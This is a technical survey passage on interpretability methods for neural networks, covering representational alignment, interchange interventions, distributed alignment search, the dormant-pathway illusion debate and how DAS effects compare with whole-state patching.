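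The result is puzzling, though, because independently trained networks number their hidden units differently, so there is no reason to expect a direction in one network's weights to match the same direction in another's. An easy control would be to randomly reorder each network's hidden units, which doesn't change its outputs. If the reordered networks fit the subspace equally well, the subspace may be large enough to hold almost any network, or it may capture something that doesn't depend on the numbering, such as the shapes of convolutional filters. Kaushik and colleagues also give a theorem about when a shared subspace can be estimated reliably, but they state that it doesn't prove such a subspace exists.

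### What agreement after alignment shows

If a rotation fitted on some inputs also aligns two networks' representations of held-out inputs, and does so well above a shuffled control, the networks arrange the held-out inputs in a similar way. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations limits how much the signals decoded from them can differ on average. Because the limit applies only to the average, a particular concept may still be much easier to decode from one network than from the other.

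The networks may not have learned this similar arrangement. Wide layers with random weights roughly preserve which inputs resemble each other, so two untrained networks can also agree after alignment. Comparing their agreement with that of trained networks of the same architecture shows how much training adds. Agreement also depends on the inputs. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), scrambling the words lowered agreement between models less under Procrustes and linear prediction than under a measure that compares distances between inputs without fitting a map. A fitted map may hide some of the differences that unusual inputs bring out.

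Agreement also doesn't show that the networks use the aligned subspaces in the same way. McCann removed individual components of the bracket models, such as attention heads, and measured how much the loss increased. Even after alignment, these increases correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between seeds, although the models' outputs were almost identical.

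## Testing by intervention whether a subspace carries a concept

A subspace can reappear with new prompts, new analysis seeds and even, after alignment, a new network, yet play no part in producing the output. To test whether it plays a part, researchers change the component of an activation that lies in the subspace and observe the output. In the studies of Fisher-based and in-context subspaces, researchers found the subspaces by other means and then checked them with such interventions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the intervention to find the subspace, so a large effect may partly result from the training.

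### Exchanging part of an activation

An interchange intervention needs two inputs. The researcher runs the network on a *source* input and records the activation h_s at one layer and token. The network then runs on a *base* input, whose activation at the same place is h_b. If the k columns of R form an orthonormal basis of the subspace, the researcher replaces h_b by

$$h = h_b + RR^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

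and lets the network finish its computation. Inside the subspace, the new activation equals the source's. Perpendicular to the subspace, it equals the base's. With k = d the formula replaces the whole activation, which is called *whole-state patching*.

To predict the result of an exchange, the researcher needs a *causal model*, a small algorithm that the network might be following. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. Their causal model combines a starting month with an offset. Suppose the base question asks for two months after April and the source question asks for six months after October. If a subspace carries only the starting month, replacing its contents in the base run with those from the source run should produce December, two months after October. Leaving the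 activation unchanged would instead give June, and copying all of it from the source run would give April.

DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and trains R by gradient descent to make such exchanges succeed. With yᵢ* for the answer that the causal model predicts for pair i after the exchange, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$L(R) = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log p\big(y_i^* \mid h_i(R)\big), \qquad R^\top R = I,$$

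where p is the probability the network gives that answer when it continues from the modified activation hᵢ(R). The constraint limits the search to rotations of activation space. Some limit of this kind is necessary, since Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that without any restriction on the map between network and algorithm, a successful alignment no longer means anything.

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of test pairs on which the modified network gives the predicted answer. An IIA score needs a baseline for comparison, because guessing between two equally common answers is right half the time. IIA also doesn't measure how far the network's top answer scores above the others.

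The loss doesn't determine k. Feucht and colleagues tried 1 to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 1 to 16 for hours and ordinary addition, and kept the k with the highest test accuracy. This was usually the largest k they tried, and an even larger one might have scored higher, because a larger subspace gives the training more freedom. The chosen k is therefore not an estimate of the concept's dimension. Choosing k on the test pairs also slightly inflates the reported accuracy.

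### From single neurons to rotated subspaces

Before DAS, researchers looked for a variable by exchanging sets of neurons. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS in 2023 and compared it with such a search on a task called hierarchical equality. A small network receives two pairs of objects and outputs whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The causal model first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. DAS found subspaces for these two results in which exchanges worked almost perfectly, while a brute-force search over neurons did much worse.

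Exchanging the values of individual neurons can fail to isolate a concept that is stored along a direction spanning several neurons. Let E₁ be +1 if the first pair in the input matches and −1 if it doesn't, and define E₂ the same way for the second pair. Suppose a network has two neurons, which store E₁ + E₂ and E₁ − E₂. The activation is (2, 0) for a base input in which both pairs match and (−2, 0) for a source input in which neither pair matches. Replacing the base's first neuron value with the source's gives (−2, 0), which changes both E₁ and E₂. Replacing the second neuron's value changes nothing. Replacing only the component along (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, −2), which correctly encodes a first pair that differs and a second that matches.

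DAS has also done well on larger models. One part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, ranks methods by how well they locate a causal model's variables. DAS performed best, and SAE features were no better than neurons.

Some of MIB's tests come from RAVEL, a data set about entities with several attributes. A successful exchange might have to change a city's country without changing its language. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) points out that whole-state patching should fail on such pairs because it transfers every attribute, and MIB reports that it fails. If exchanging a subspace succeeds, the subspace has separated one attribute from the others, at least for the pairs tested. In a 2025 competition that extended MIB, some newer methods scored higher than DAS.

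### The dormant-pathway dispute

According to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, an interchange can create the variable that the researcher is looking for. An exchange along a direction v affects the output only if the two activations differ along v and later layers respond to v. A direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

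The activations on the two inputs differ along the disconnected direction, but this difference doesn't affect any later layer. A change along the dormant direction would affect later layers, but the activations have the same component along it on both inputs.

Their toy network, which Tanyel and Ayvaz also analyse, stores an input x as the activation (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃. The output is therefore always x, and it always comes from the third coordinate. With x = 1 for the base and x = 3 for the source, the possible exchanges give:

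| What is exchanged | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole activation | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| First coordinate (disconnected) | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

Intervening on the direction in the last row works as well as intervening on the third coordinate, although the two are perpendicular. The intervention turns a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second coordinate, which is zero on every ordinary input. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would give this direction a perfect score.

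A transformer's MLPs have many disconnected directions, because an MLP's neurons affect the rest of the network only through a matrix that maps them to the smaller residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so activation changes within a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the network. Makelov and colleagues argue that an illusory direction probably exists in every MLP layer between two components that pass a feature along the residual stream.

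Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find an illusory direction in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John going to the store. Exchanging this single direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Exchanging the whole layer increased it by 8%, and earlier work had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to this task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that they consider faithful, because further experiments on the mechanism supported it. They regard the residual stream as less prone to the illusion.

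The same algebra may explain earlier reports that editing a fact sometimes succeeds at layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Exchanging one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one change in a layer's weights, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and correct. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. They would treat any well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion" (quoted in Tanyel and Ayvaz).

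The algebra is undisputed, and the disagreement is partly about how to describe it. In the toy network, an exchange along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers the output by 2, while one along the illusory direction raises it by 2. One can therefore say that the first two coordinates contain the variable twice, with opposite effects that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description but find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such cancelling pairs.

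Whether an inactive pathway is relevant also depends on what the researcher wants to explain. It can't explain how the network produced its answer to an ordinary prompt, but it can help explain what the network could do after a change to its activations. Evidence that some natural prompts activate the dormant direction would narrow the disagreement, and Tanyel and Ayvaz list this as an open question.

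A simple test is to remove the part of a direction that later layers can't respond to, then repeat the exchange. In the toy network, this leaves only the second coordinate, and the effect disappears. For an MLP, a researcher can compute from the weights which directions later layers can't respond to. This is harder for the residual stream, because what later layers respond to depends on the activation itself.

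### Effects larger than the whole state's

A direction found by DAS often changes the output more than whole-state patching does, although the whole state contains the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with a first-order approximation. Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Exchanging a unit direction u moves the activation by (u·Δ)u, so the output changes by about

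$$e(u) = (w\cdot u)(u\cdot\Delta).$$

For any set of d perpendicular unit directions, these effects add up to the effect of the whole state:

$$\sum_{i=1}^d (w\cdot u_i)(u_i\cdot\Delta) = w\cdot\Delta .$$

A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts have a negative total effect. Take Δ = (1, 1) and w = (3, −1). The whole state has an effect of 3 − 1 = 2. The first coordinate has an effect of 3, and the second has −1. The largest effect of any single direction is

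$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big) = \tfrac12(2+\sqrt{20}) = 3.24,$$

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and Δ, at about (0.97, 0.23). Exchanging it moves the activation by (1.17, 0.28). The first coordinate moves further than it did between the two inputs, because that increases the output, and the second moves less, because it lowers the output.

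Cross-entropy keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, so it favours directions near this maximum. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the effect of the training objective on 90 tasks and fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the *readout*, the last layer's output at the last token. The prediction depends on the input only through the readout, so patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as switching to the source input. They call this effect T and measure it in log odds. They did not run every model on every task, and they kept 1,168 model-task combinations.

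DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,103 of them. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. With the same network, data and starting directions, changing the loss to a squared error with T as its target gave a median distance from T of 3.0%, so the excess must come mostly from the objective.

Inside the network, they compared the effect of DAS at each place with G, the effect of patching the whole state there. In six small models, DAS with cross-entropy significantly exceeded G at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. With squared error, DAS still exceeded G by a median of 0.09 T when the target was T, but its effects were close to G when the target was G. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

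Much of the excess inside the network depends on attention. A learned direction can make the last token attend more strongly to the modified token, even where whole-state patching does not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention patterns at their values for the base input, 58% of the summed excess over G disappeared, but 90% of the summed effect of whole-state patching remained.

They propose reporting every learned effect next to that of whole-state patching at the same place. Because a place may matter only in combination with another, they also exchange it together with one other region of the same layer, and use the larger contribution as the reference. They attribute any excess to the objective. If the reference isn't above zero, they advise against taking the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place. Repeating the measurement with fixed attention shows how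 much of the effect depends on it. The table gives some of their results for a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, as multiples of T:

| Place | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | Removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

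By DAS alone, "cherished" at layer 10 would look more important than "sweet" at layer 8. Whole-state patching reverses the order.

Comparing methods with whole-state patching also changes the meaning of some published rankings. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, ranks methods by the size of their effects. The median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching at every published model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code mixes up the token positions of base and source, which affects 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this, mean differences and linear probes came close to whole-state patching, and DAS still exceeded it. MIB mostly measures accuracy, so a method can't score higher than whole-state patching when whole-state patching already gets every answer right.

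An excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. In the example with w = (3, −1), the first coordinate does contribute 3, and the network might use the second for a separate feature that works against it. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation on grammatical agreement, where the original pairs changed the noun itself as well as its grammatical number. The excess was about as large with pairs that changed only whether the noun was singular or plural. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

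The check can also miss an illusion. In the toy network, patching the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation, so the ratio is 1. Whole-state patching is also the wrong reference when the causal model predicts something other than the source's answer, as in the exchange that should produce December.

The appendices compare directions from different training runs at the readout. Each run started from a different random direction and used a different data order. After one pass through the data, the median absolute cosine between directions trained with cross-entropy was 0.979, an angle of about 12 degrees. After ten passes it was 0.995, or about 6 degrees. For random directions in 2,048 dimensions it would be around 0.02. DAS is therefore highly reproducible across analysis seeds in this setting, but it reproduces the direction that suits the training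 objective, along with that direction's inflated effect. Testing on new prompts doesn't necessarily reveal the inflation either. On held-out sentence templates for the task with two names, the effect was above T in all 13 models tested.

### One addition mechanism for several tasks

Feucht and colleagues trained DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, always at the last token of the prompt. For the three cyclic tasks, IIA for the starting value and the offset was above 95% just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after it, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while IIA for the answer reached 100%. The shift happened at a similar point in the model for ordinary addition. This suggests that the same MLP combines the two numbers in every task.

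We can compare these subspaces directly using principal angles. Feucht and colleagues report that the overlap between subspaces for the same variable in different tasks peaks at similar layers. Two random 8-dimensional subspaces of Llama's 4,096 dimensions have an average overlap of 0.002, and even their smallest principal angle is about 85 degrees. Sharing one direction out of eight would therefore put the overlap far above chance. Subspaces for other variables at the same layer would be a stricter baseline.

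Exchanges between tasks provide stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues took the activation for 6 + 8 and inserted part of it into a question about months, using the subspaces for both tasks together. If the model counts months as numbers, the answer should be February, the month that corresponds to 14. At layer 18, these exchanges gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks. For months, they were about as accurate as the model without intervention. In the opposite direction, inserting "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, or occasionally 114.

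DAS was not trained on exchanges between tasks, so its objective can't have produced this result directly. A general push towards one answer couldn't explain it either, because different sums led to different answers. When the model got a question about months wrong, such as twenty months after October, the exchange still recovered the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time. In those cases the model had apparently added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

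To find the neurons responsible, the researchers also calculated what fraction of each layer 18 MLP neuron's output vector length lies in the DAS subspace for the answer. For addition, 28 neurons had a fraction above 0.4, where chance is about 0.06 for a 16-dimensional subspace. These 28 included all the neurons selected for the cyclic tasks except one for hours. Setting the 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%.

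These neurons are active in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than months or weekdays. Llama represents months and weekdays in circles at the token that names them. At the last token, however, the researchers couldn't reliably find such a circle until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition. PCA on the earlier token would find a clear circle that matches the concept, but the model doesn't seem to add by rotating around it.

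### When geometry and function disagree

The DAS subspaces for different tasks need not be close, even though the tasks share neurons. A neuron's output vector can have projections of 0.4 times its length onto each of two perpendicular subspaces, because the squares of these fractions add up to 0.32, which is below the limit of 1. Two tasks could therefore use the same neuron while their subspaces have zero overlap.

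Nearby subspaces can also have very different effects. Two 16-dimensional subspaces with an overlap of 0.94 may differ in just one dimension. If the output depends only on the dimension that the second subspace lacks, exchanging activations within the first subspace changes the answer, but doing so within the second does not.

For single directions, the formula e(u) = (w·u)(u·Δ) gives the size of the problem. When Tanyel and Ayvaz considered tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change in the activation and the direction that affects the output was 79.7 degrees. At this angle, the first-order effects of directions in the plane of the two are:

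| Direction | Overlap with the average change | Effect relative to whole state |
|---|---|---|
| 10° from the average change, away from the output direction | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Average change | 1 | 1 |
| 10° from the average change, towards the output direction | 0.97 | 1.91 |
| Halfway to the output direction | 0.59 | 3.30 |
| Output direction | 0.03 | 1 |

A tilt of 10 degrees can almost double the effect or almost eliminate it, although the overlap is 0.97 in both cases. The average change and the output direction have the same effect even though they are nearly perpendicular. The values in the table are calculated from the approximation, but measurements agree with them for the output direction, whose median effect was 1.000 T.

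The same tilt matters much less near the maximum, where two runs that end 12 degrees apart would differ in effect by only about 7% if one of them is exactly at the maximum and the tilt stays in this plane. The objective therefore affects how well the angle between two runs predicts the difference in their effects. Cross-entropy tends to lead all runs to roughly the same peak, but many directions can have an effect of exactly T, so runs trained with the squared error could end at different directions and still produce similar outputs. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained with the squared error, the resulting direction was typically 60 degrees from the one their approximation identified as optimal, even though the predicted effects differed by only a few percent.

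Interchange effects depend on the inner product, as principal angles do. The inner product determines which part of an activation is perpendicular to the subspace, and the exchange leaves that part unchanged.

To test whether two subspaces are functionally equivalent, a researcher can apply both exchanges to the same pairs of inputs and compare the outputs for each pair. Equal averages aren't enough, because the two subspaces might work on different halves of the pairs. The pairs should include kinds of prompts that neither subspace was trained on. Even then, equal outputs don't prove that the exchanges work in the same way. In the toy network, exchanging the third coordinate gives the same output as exchanging along the illusory direction for every pair of inputs. Only the activations differ, because the illusory exchange can make the second coordinate nonzero, which no ordinary input does.
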